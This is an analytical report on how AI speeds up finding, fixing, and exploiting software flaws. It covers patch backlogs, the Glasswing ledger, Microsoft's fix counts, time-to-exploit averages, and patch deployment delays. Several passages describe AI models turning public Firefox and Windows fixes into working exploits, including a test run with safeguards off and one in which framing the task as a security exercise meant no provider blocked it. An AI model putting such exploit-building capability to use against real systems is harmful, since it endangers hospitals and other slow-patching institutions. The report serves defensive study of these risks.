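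AI-written code could also be harder to search for flaws. In a footnote to its claim that defenders can find every flaw, Mozilla warns that AI may produce programs too complicated for people to understand. The complexity of flaws might then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. That would undermine Mozilla's argument, which relies on Firefox having been designed so that people could understand it. The size of this effect is uncertain, and depends partly on whether companies insist on code that people can follow, as Mozilla recommends for browsers and operating systems.

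In May 2026, Mozilla planned to add an AI search for flaws to the automatic tests that run on new code, so that each change would be checked before it became part of the browser. This is like the third phase that Adkins and colleagues describe. Mozilla expected the models to do at least as well with individual changes as with whole files. Such a check can keep the stock of flaws low even if the stock never reaches zero. For small, critical parts of a program, a formal proof may rule out a whole class of flaw.

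### Software that nobody searches

The calculations so far apply to a company that still maintains its program and can pay for the searches. Many institutions also depend on old systems whose makers no longer look for flaws. The blogger jyn pointed out in September 2026 that a patched version of Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012.

Attackers can keep searching old systems for flaws after defenders stop maintaining them. In the same post, jyn estimates that GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller and faster version of GLM-5.3, runs on hardware that costs about $5,000 to $15,000. An attacker could use such a model to search an abandoned program. Fixing a flaw in a current version can also make older versions more dangerous, because an attacker can check whether they contain the same mistake.

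An average for the whole field would hide this problem. Suppose 90 percent of hospitals use a maintained document program with ten findable flaws and the other 10 percent use an abandoned one with 500. The average hospital has 59, but almost all of the danger is in the second group. An estimate should treat that group separately and assume that its flaws won't decrease until the hospitals replace the program or disconnect the machines that run it.

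## Measure how fast reported flaws are fixed

If a program still has maintainers, the time to measure runs from the day the document company receives a report of a flaw to the day it releases a patch. In that time the company has to confirm the report, check that it isn't a duplicate, rank it, and write and test the patch. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found little use of AI for sorting reports or repairing flaws. By late 2026, AI models could help with every step, but they were much better at some than at others.

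### Confirming, removing duplicates and ranking

A report is easiest to confirm when it includes a working exploit, because an engineer can run it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software. Arapov called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but said that Anthropic's, even unedited, were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better.

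Those reports came before the launch of OSS Scanner, a service that sends Anthropic's AI findings to open-source projects without human review. Professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version, covering 48 projects. They judged 85 worth reporting, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Models can compare two reports quickly, but they can't recognize a duplicate of a report that someone else has kept private.

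Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had a much worse experience. Garrity (2026) recounts in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that five findings from Mythos Preview turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Of 34 reports in a later batch, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

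Part of the difference comes from disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability. Suppose the document program crashes when its own administrator enters a bad setting. A tester can reproduce the crash, but the company may reply that administrators can already shut the program down, so the crash gives an attacker nothing. Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can be wrong about a project's security assumptions. curl is only one project, but its maintainers have to check the reports they receive, however accurate reports are on average.

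Ranking is the weakest of these early steps. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. He suspects that better instructions would help. If so, the company could tell the model how customers use the program.

### Writing and testing the patch

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested whether AI systems could find and patch flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the 2025 final in *SoK*. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. A patch earned up to six points and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, with fewer points for late work. The organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs, which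 helped them catch patches that stopped one attack on a flaw but not another.

Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The patched flaws were 68 percent of all those planted and 80 percent of those found. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them.

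DARPA's average cost of $152 per task is not the cost of a fix, because a "task" could be a proof, a patch, a check of someone else's report, or a bundle of linked results, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. That figure includes the cost of finding the flaws and is higher than one team would need to spend, because seven teams worked on the same programs.

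Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had also used their systems outside the contest, finding 83 flaws in more than 30 projects. DARPA's program manager considered the systems' ability to test patches automatically especially valuable, because operators of critical infrastructure often struggle to test patches on their unusual equipment.

AI-written patches did much worse in a test on harder flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 6,080 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six recent flaws, each needing changes in several places.

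| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31 percent when the models received correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, and fell to 15 percent when that information was wrong. So a mistake in confirming a flaw can also lead to a bad patch. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked a known attack route but left the underlying weakness in place.

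Each attempt cost between $2 and $3. About one in four produced a clean patch, so the company would pay roughly $10 for each clean patch, but an engineer would still have to work out which attempt had produced it. 1Password's figures leave out the cost of that work.

The 26 percent figure shouldn't stand for AI repair in general. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet deliberately chose hard flaws for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* and gave the models wrong information in some of the tests. They also had the two models grade the patches, averaged the grades and had people review disagreements, so errors that both models made could have gone unnoticed. GPT-5.5 did far better on the memory flaws in the test by Heldt and colleagues. An estimate should use a success rate measured on flaws like those found in practice and assume that an expert still reviews each patch.

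### When reports arrive faster than fixes

Suppose the document company's repair team can fix 100 flaws a month, one at a time. If the reports arrive at random and the repair times vary, the standard waiting-line formula gives

average days from report to fix = 30 / (100 − flaws reported per month)

| Flaws reported per month | Average time to a fix | Average number unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
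| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by about 10 a month |

Going from 80 reports a month to 95 makes the average time from report to fix four times as long, because the team has much less spare time to catch up after a busy week. At 110 reports a month, the team never catches up. After a year, about 120 flaws are waiting, and a new one waits about five weeks.

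False reports use up the same team's time. Suppose rejecting a false report takes a fifth as long as fixing a real flaw. If the company receives reports of 80 real flaws a month and, like curl, gets 19 false reports for every six real flaws, it will have about 253 false reports to reject. That takes as much time as 51 fixes, so the team would need capacity for 131 fixes a month. With almost no false reports, the team would fix each of the same 80 flaws in a day and a half.

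Even an overloaded team can fix dangerous flaws quickly if it can tell which ones they are. Suppose 110 real flaws arrive each month and the team drops other work whenever a serious one comes in. If 51.3 percent are serious, as the maintainers' ratings suggest, about 56 flaws a month get priority, and the team fixes each in about 17 hours on average. If the company relies on Claude's ratings instead, about 101 get priority, which is more than the team can fix, so even the serious flaws wait longer and longer.

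If a model halved the team's work on each flaw, the team could fix 200 a month instead of 100. With 110 flaws reported a month, the average time to fix one would then fall to eight hours. But if separate testers could still check only 100 patches a month, the backlog would move to them and keep growing.

Finding more flaws can leave defenders worse off if they go unfixed. An unfixed flaw is as useful to an attacker as it was before anyone reported it, and an attacker could now also learn about it by stealing the report. If each report has a 1 percent chance of leaking each month, a backlog of 120 reports produces about one leak a month. An attacker may also find a flaw independently before the company fixes it, in which case the company gained nothing by finding it first.

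Publication deadlines add to the danger. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If reports to the document company rose to 200 a month, the backlog would pass 300 in three months. New reports would then wait more than 90 days, so researchers could publish flaws before the company had fixed them. It therefore matters that findings from OSS Scanner carry no mandatory deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

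Researchers can also report flaws more slowly, as some maintainers have asked Anthropic to do, but the backlog then builds up with the researchers instead. In May 2026, Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed flaws rated high or critical. A company that can't repair more flaws gains little from finding them faster, unless the new search turns up flaws more dangerous than those already waiting.

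### How to read the Glasswing ledger

Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software shows how large such a backlog can get. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported a total of 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's count of them:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
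|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Some of the 5,276 findings in the first three groups may still turn out to be false. Poireault describes them as validated, but the total excludes only duplicates and withdrawn findings. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

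The ledger's count of fixed flaws is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts findings that maintainers have fixed, whether or not they answered the report. The dashboard's count rose from 421 in early September to 629 in November, or about 26 fixes a week. It had risen by about 22 a week since May, when The Next Web gave the figure as 97. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, argues that repair has stalled, but it bases this on the ledger, which gained only 15 fixes between early September and November.

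Even so, maintainers were falling behind. The ledger's count of findings reported or fixed rose by about 2,800 between September and November, more than 13 times the number of new fixes on the dashboard. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so some of those reports may have gone out earlier, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Anthropic's 94.2 percent rate of valid findings covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. VulnCheck is right that the rate isn't the share of reports that maintainers will find useful. VulnCheck also argues that the growing number of duplicates shows other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That may explain some of them, but a finding can also duplicate another of Anthropic's own. In September, Garrity counted 18 findings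 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is clearer evidence of rediscovery.

Many of the unfixed reports are recent, some are false and others describe minor flaws. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, which saves its maintainers work but lets attackers see those flaws before a fix exists. VulnCheck linked 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of those flaws. Attackers may use more of them later, so the low number doesn't show that the rest are harmless.

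Organizations fixing their own code can move much faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with it, mostly in their own companies' code. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Checking findings more carefully before reporting them may also help. KIberblick checks each finding from its own AI search before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. But it covers only 15 projects, so it puts far less strain on maintainers than Anthropic does.

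### What Microsoft's fixes show

Microsoft has greatly increased the number of flaws it fixes. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) gives the figures for July through September. Krebs reports the October figure in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) and the November figure in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

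| Month in 2026 | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| July | 570 |
| August | 400 |
| September | 974 |
| October | More than 1,400 |
| November | 1,093 |

A year earlier, Microsoft was averaging around 100 fixes a month. It credits AI with helping to find and fix so many flaws. This is strong evidence that a large company can both find and fix flaws faster, although the figures don't show how much of the work AI did.

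The fix counts also don't show whether Microsoft is catching up. If it confirmed 1,000 new flaws in October, its backlog shrank by about 400, but if it confirmed 2,000, the backlog grew by about 600. Fixing more flaws also doesn't mean that Microsoft removed proportionately more danger. Only one of the flaws fixed in October was already in use by attackers, and the US government had by then added just 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026.

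An estimate should instead be based on a group of confirmed, serious flaws tracked from the day they are reported. Suppose the document company receives 100 in March and has fixed 60 after 30 days and 85 after 90 days. An average based only on the fixed flaws would leave out the 15 still open. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw may have the same problem, since it dates from May, when maintainers had not yet patched 455 of the 530 flaws.

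## Measure how fast a published fix becomes an attack

A fix helps attackers as well as customers, because it shows where the flaw was. The document company's program might have two million lines of code, and the patch for the eight-year-old mistake might change nine of them. An attacker who compares the two versions can concentrate on those nine lines.

An exploit built this way works only until the customer installs the patch, so

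time open to attack = patch gap − time to build the exploit

In the earlier example, the hospital's patch gap was 42 days, and the first seven passed before the company released the patch. An attacker who needs 22 days to build an exploit can use it on the hospital for 20 days. One who needs half a day can use it for 41.5 days, and the hospital has no patch to install for the first 6.5 of those. Cutting the half day to an hour would add only 11 hours. Once exploits take hours, an estimate depends more on how many fixes attackers can exploit, and at what price, than on further gains in speed.

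### Why defenders used to have weeks

Ablon and Bogart's 2017 RAND study of a private group's secret exploits found that the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. Threatpost reported that 71 percent of the exploits took no more than 30 days and that the slowest took two and a half years. The group's members were skilled and already understood the flaw, while an attacker starting from a patch first had to work out what it fixed.

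*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) lists how long after a patch some exploits and attacks appeared. Of 25 flaws exploited after a patch that the security firm Mandiant analyzed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in companies' remote-access equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch. WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between Windows computers in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch. But WannaCry is a poor measure of how long it takes to turn a fix into an attack, because it used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built before the patch existed and that had leaked a month before the attack.

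Defenders could never count on having weeks to install a fix, but few people could turn one into an attack, and each of them could study only a limited number of patches at once.

### What Anthropic's models did with known fixes

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much of the work a model can do alone. They tested it on 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages. For each fix, the model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but no internet access or description of the flaw. It first had to trigger the flaw, crashing the old version but not the fixed one. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file the engine is supposed to block access to.

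A second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the model had to compare compiled programs. It also had automatic reconstructions of the code, which lacked most of the original names, and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. An exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| Model | Firefox flaws triggered, out of 18 | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered, out of 21 | Windows exploits |
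|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview triggered its first Firefox flaw in about 12 minutes and had its first exploit in just under an hour. All eight exploits took about 12 hours, but the median Firefox fix was released to users 19 days after it became visible. On Windows, the eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

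Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were much closer at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. Triggering had also improved quickly, as Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, had triggered only two of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview was also more consistent than Opus 4.8. In a further test with 50 tries at each Firefox flaw, it triggered seven of them every time, while Opus 4.8 triggered only one every time. Consistency matters less to an attacker than to a tester, because an attacker can retry in private.

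Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had put 14 of the 21 in its two lowest groups. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for at least one in the lowest group. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to change. A hospital that uses the ratings to decide which patches can wait may be delaying fixes for flaws that a model could exploit within hours.

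The tests cover only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the engine alone, and in the full browser an attacker would usually still have to escape the sandbox. The Windows exploits assumed that the attacker could already run programs on the machine. Nobody had to choose victims, reach them or avoid detection. Anthropic also pointed the model at each fix, whereas a real attacker would have to pick out the security fixes from the program's other changes. The tests ran with safeguards off, on a model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders.

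Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so attackers may see a fix before any user can install it. Microsoft normally reveals a change to Windows by releasing the patch, so customers can start installing it as soon as attackers can start studying it. For Windows, the patch gap is therefore the same as the deployment latency.

### An open-weight model against the whole browser

Epoch AI's experiment filled several of these gaps. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox and only the information public on the day of its release. The model had to build a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords.

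Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until it ships them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that researchers told GLM-5.3 to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released version, then gave it no more help. The model recognized the security fixes and chose which flaws to exploit.

The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26, 2026. The fastest success took about 12 of the 48 hours allowed for each attempt, and attacking each version cost about $1,000. Each version was current for about a week, so an attacker as fast as the model could have had several days to use an exploit before the next version came out. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and none of the companies that provided the model blocked the task.

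The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline copy of the conditions an attacker would face. If a criminal group had to spend $100,000 once and then $1,000 on each version, its first exploit would cost $101,000, but the average over 50 versions would be $3,000. The group might also need less preparation than a research team that has to keep its experiments away from real users.

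The results for the six versions are also less independent than they look. To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. Cornelißen reports that the model found this flaw again by itself in every attempt. The experiment therefore measures a combination of copying fixes and finding new flaws, and keeping every fix secret would have stopped only the copying. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Firefox 159 fixed it on October 27. Similar attacks should now be harder, though nobody knows by how much.

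Even if each fix has a low chance of leading to an exploit, attackers may still be able to exploit most releases. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 167 security fixes in Firefox 159 and 52 in a Chrome update from the same week. If attackers could see all of those fixes early, and each independently had a 1 percent chance of leading to an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit would be 81 percent for Firefox and 41 percent for Chrome. The true rates are unknown, because Epoch AI counted successes per release rather than per fix, and Xiao and colleagues chose fixes from only one part of the browser.

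GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, where Epoch AI also spent around $100,000. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Still, roughly equal spending on the two browsers gave very different results, so the Firefox figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for all software. Epoch AI also hasn't tested whether open-weight models can work from finished programs, as Mythos Preview did on Windows.

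Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla found signs that GLM-5.3 could use some fixes to work out how to exploit flaws that stronger models had found. Since February, Mozilla had released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Defenders' head start with closed models lets them fix flaws that attackers might have found later, but attackers with weaker models can learn from each fix about a flaw they might never have found themselves. The head start still helps customers who install the fixes in time.

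Newer closed models may exploit a larger share of known flaws. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary user greater control of the system. These numbers are far larger than those in either experiment, but unless the model started from the published fixes, they don't measure how well attackers can turn fixes into exploits.

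### What Mandiant's averages measure

People who argue that attacks have become faster often cite time-to-exploit figures from Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins. Mandiant averages the time from the patch to the first attack, across flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. If the attack came before the patch, the time is negative. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the figures up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the later ones.

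| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimated) | −7 days |

Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) concludes that defenders once had about two months to install a fix and that this window has now inverted. The average can't show that, because it combines zero-days with flaws that attackers first used as N-days. If z is the share of zero-days, a the average time for zero-days and b the average for N-days, then

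average time-to-exploit = z × a + (1 − z) × b

Only b bears on how fast attackers copy fixes. These invented figures show how the average can fall by the same amount for two different reasons:

| Case | Share of zero-days | Average zero-day attack | Average N-day attack | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 20 days before the patch | 30 days after | 10 days |
| More zero-days | 70% | 20 days before the patch | 30 days after | −5 days |
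| Faster copying | 40% | 20 days before the patch | 5 days after | −5 days |

A hospital that takes 20 days to install a patch finishes before the average N-day attack in the middle row but after it in the bottom row, even though both rows have the same overall average.

The mix did shift toward zero-days in 2023. Mandiant's summary for that year, which matthewnichols (2024) posted on a Google forum as *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, counts 97 zero-days and 41 N-days, and reports a wider gap between them than in earlier years. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a similar finding from the Five Eyes, an alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Attackers first used most of the top exploited flaws of 2023 as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022. Some of the change may come from defenders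 getting better at detecting zero-days, which would lower the average even if attackers did nothing new.

Attackers also got faster at using N-days, which Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* lists as another reason for the fall to five days. But in 2023 they were still most likely to start using an N-day within a month of the patch, rather than within hours, and CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that they took more than six months to exploit two of them.

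AI can't explain most of the fall, because the average had already dropped from 63 days to five by 2023, before AI agents were common. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a figure of −7 days for 2025 but adds that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI. Attackers couldn't download GLM-5.3 until August 2026, so the series doesn't cover their use of it.

The dates are uncertain as well. CPO Magazine notes that victims often don't disclose when the first attack happened, or give only the month or quarter. If a patch came out on March 15 and the first attack happened "in March," time-to-exploit could be anything from −14 to 16 days. With errors that large, the move from −1 to −7 days may not reflect a real change.

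An analyst could measure copying directly by taking every security fix from a given month, noting the day each first became visible, and recording which flaws attackers began using only after that day. The count should include flaws that nobody attacked. The results will usually show longer delays than the laboratory tests, because a working exploit may not lead to an attack. Mandiant found no consistent link between when an exploit was published and when attackers started using it. The field data are better suited to judging the risk to a typical hospital, while the laboratory times are more relevant to a target that a capable attacker badly wants.

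Patches are still useful when the average is negative, because a patch for a zero-day protects customers who haven't been attacked yet. The Five Eyes found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after it becomes public, and that the flaw becomes less useful to them over time.

### What software makers can change

Software makers can't stop attackers from studying their fixes, but they can release updates more often so that attackers have less time to use what they learn. Mozilla has halved Firefox's main release cycle and now ships smaller updates about once a week instead of once a month. Google also updates Chrome weekly. Suppose fixes become visible at a steady rate and each release then needs four days of testing. With monthly releases, customers wait an average of 19 days after a fix becomes visible: 15 for the next release date and four for testing. Weekly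 releases cut the average wait to 7.5 days, and daily releases cut it to 4.5, most of which is testing.

Mozilla can go faster in an emergency. It fixed a flaw within 21 hours after a hacking event in 2024, and in 2025 it released fixes the same day researchers announced the second of two exploits. Fixing one or two urgent flaws this quickly is much easier than fixing 167. Less testing raises the chance that a patch breaks something, and after a few bad patches customers may put off installing new ones. A hospital that tests every update itself would also have about four times as many to test if updates arrived weekly instead of monthly.

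The company can instead keep fixes private until it ships them. If the document company had done so, the hospital's patch gap would have been 35 days instead of 42. For an open-source project, this means giving up some of the public review that catches bad patches, and it is hardest for projects whose volunteers work entirely in public. They still have reason to try. Cornelißen mentions that someone scanned a security fix ten minutes after a maintainer of the programming language OCaml proposed it.

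Partial secrecy is easier but seems to help less. Mozilla has resumed withholding regression tests until the patch is out. These tests check that an old mistake hasn't come back, so they can reveal how the flaw works. But Xiao and colleagues had removed them from the fixes they gave Mythos Preview, and it still triggered 14 of the 18 flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer write that Mozilla also restricts access to its reports on fixed flaws until most users have the update. This still makes attackers do more work, but Mythos Preview succeeded without those reports too. GLM-5.3 recognized the fixes even though their descriptions were vague. To keep the information from attackers, a company has to hide the changed code itself, which works only until the release.

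Mozilla's newest plan is to release fixes in stages, because the sandbox usually forces an attacker to combine two flaws. Suppose a release contains fixes for 12 flaws in the part that displays pages and three in the sandbox. An attacker who sees all the fixes early has up to 36 pairs to try. If Mozilla publishes and ships the 12 page fixes first, and then publishes the three sandbox fixes, customers will already have the page fixes by the time an attacker can see the sandbox fixes. Antipov reports that Mozilla intends to do this but has set no date. It would have to coordinate several development processes, and it doesn't want to slow down repairs.

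Holding back the sandbox fixes leaves those flaws open for longer. If attackers have a 2 percent chance of finding one during the wait, the delay is probably worth it. If they have the same model that found the flaws for Mozilla, the chance might be 50 percent, and waiting could do more harm than good. Separating the fixes also fails against an attacker who already has an unpublished sandbox flaw, because that flaw might work with any of the 12 page flaws. GLM-5.3 got past the most recent Firefox versions in a similar way, by combining one flaw from a published fix with another it found itself.

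## Measure how long fixes take to reach every institution

A fix from Mozilla protects only the people who install it, however quickly it ships. Firefox makes this easy because it downloads updates in the background and needs only a restart. The hospital took 35 days to install the patch for its document program, and some of its medical devices may not get theirs for years. An exploit can now appear within hours of a fix, so this deployment latency largely determines how many institutions an attacker can still reach.

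### Why a finished patch waits

Many patches wait for testing, a maintenance outage or the manufacturer's approval, as in the hospital example. Xiao and colleagues point out that N-days have done most of their harm to systems that are slow or difficult to patch. Industrial controllers and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or contracts that guarantee they will stay on. Many accept only their manufacturer's firmware (built-in software), so if the manufacturer has stopped supporting a device, its owner has no patch to install.

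Some organizations don't know which software they use, so they miss systems that need patching. Murphy and Stone describe the 2017 break-in at Equifax, a US credit reporting agency. On March 6, the maintainers of Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax began patching immediately and finished within days, but it missed one old web application because it relied on employees to know which software each application used. Attackers got in through that application on May 13. Equifax noticed at the end of July, after the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had told the company to build an accurate inventory and automate its patching, but it hadn't done either in time.

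Institutions also lack the staff time to fix every flaw. An older Cyentia Institute study, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, found that a typical organization of any size could fix only about one in ten of the flaws in its systems. Later Cyentia research, published with SecurityScorecard in 2022, found that firms with ten or fewer flaws exposed to the internet fixed half of them in about a month, while firms with hundreds took a year to fix half.

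AI should help most with inventory and staff shortages. A model could search network records for a forgotten server like the one at Equifax, or work out which of 300 patches matter to a small clinic. It can do much less when a patch has to wait for a maintenance window or the manufacturer no longer exists.

### How long installation takes now

The best recent figures come from the telecom company Verizon's latest annual study of break-ins, as reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They cover a catalog of flaws that attackers have already used, kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. In 2025, about 13,000 organizations had completely fixed only 26 percent of the catalog's flaws, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. These data predate the surge in flaws found by AI, so the surge can't have caused the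 decline.

The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion records for Verizon's research. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) follows each instance, meaning one flaw on one machine, from the day CISA added the flaw to its catalog. The reporting years run from November to October.

| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Instances still open, 2024 | Instances still open, 2025 |
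|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Qualys also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it, compared with Verizon's 43. Both figures can be right, because Qualys' median covers single machines and leaves out those that nobody patched, while Verizon appears to count a flaw as fixed only when an organization has patched every copy. For example, a hospital might patch most of its computers in nine days and the last one in 43. The 43 days matter more if an attacker needs only one way into the hospital.

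The median stayed at nine days in 2024 and 2025, while the number of instances rose 78 percent to 527 million. Abbasi (2026) concludes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that organizations worked as fast as before but had too much to patch. Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" limit for patching that depends on human approval. In each of the four years studied, about 60 percent of instances were still open a week after detection.

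Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated patching. The limit also looks less absolute when the figures are split by type of machine. The table adds the sector figures from 2022 and figures from *The 2026 State of Vulnerabilities Report* (Salisbury, 2026), written for the security testing company Synack. It also includes Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates an organization's computers automatically.

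| Systems or sector | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Computers on Windows Autopatch | Patch offered to 90% of devices | 7 days |
| Office computers and similar devices | Median time to close an exploited flaw | Usually under 14 days |
| Veeam backup software | Median for one exploited flaw | 116 days |
| Oracle WebLogic application servers | Median for one exploited flaw | 125 days |
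| Cisco network equipment | Median for one exploited flaw | 232 days |
| Public sector | Time to fix critical flaws | 52 days, down from 86 |
| Technology companies | Time to fix critical flaws | 98 days, up from 74 |
| Utilities, 2022 | Median for internet-facing flaws | 270 days |
| Finance, 2022 | Median for internet-facing flaws | 426 days |

These figures measure different things, so the table can't rank the sectors precisely. Salisbury's figures probably include the time to write a fix, since many of the flaws were in web applications. A computer that has been offered a patch may not have installed it yet, since Autopatch doesn't force a restart until day 11. Still, the gap between office computers and network equipment is far too large to come only from differences in measurement. Autopatch is fast because the machines it updates are fairly standard and their owners have approved the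 updates in advance.

There seem to be no current public figures for how long hospitals or industrial plants take to apply fixes. The older Cyentia study found that healthcare institutions took five times as long as the leading industries. An analyst estimating the risk to hospitals should therefore ask a sample of them for their records, and should keep the figures for office computers and medical devices separate, because a single average would hide the machines that get fixes slowly.

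### Turn patch times into exposure

Suppose 10,000 systems need a patch, and every 20 days their owners install it on half of those that still lack it. If h is the time it takes to halve the number,

systems unpatched on day t = 10,000 × (1/2)^(t/h)

Adding up the unpatched systems over all the days after an exploit appears gives the exposure in system-days. Ten systems that stay open for a week contribute 70. With this formula,

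exposure from day t onward = systems unpatched on day t × 1.44 × h

| | Half patched every 20 days | Half patched every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched on day 1 | 9,700 | 9,300 |
| Unpatched on day 30 | 3,500 | 1,250 |
| Exposure if the exploit appears on day 1 | 279,000 system-days | 135,000 system-days |
| Exposure if the exploit appears on day 30 | 102,000 system-days | 18,000 system-days |

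When exploits took a month to appear, organizations that patched twice as fast had 82 percent less exposure than slower ones. When an exploit appears on day 1, they have 52 percent less, and they are still more exposed than the slower organizations were when exploits took a month.

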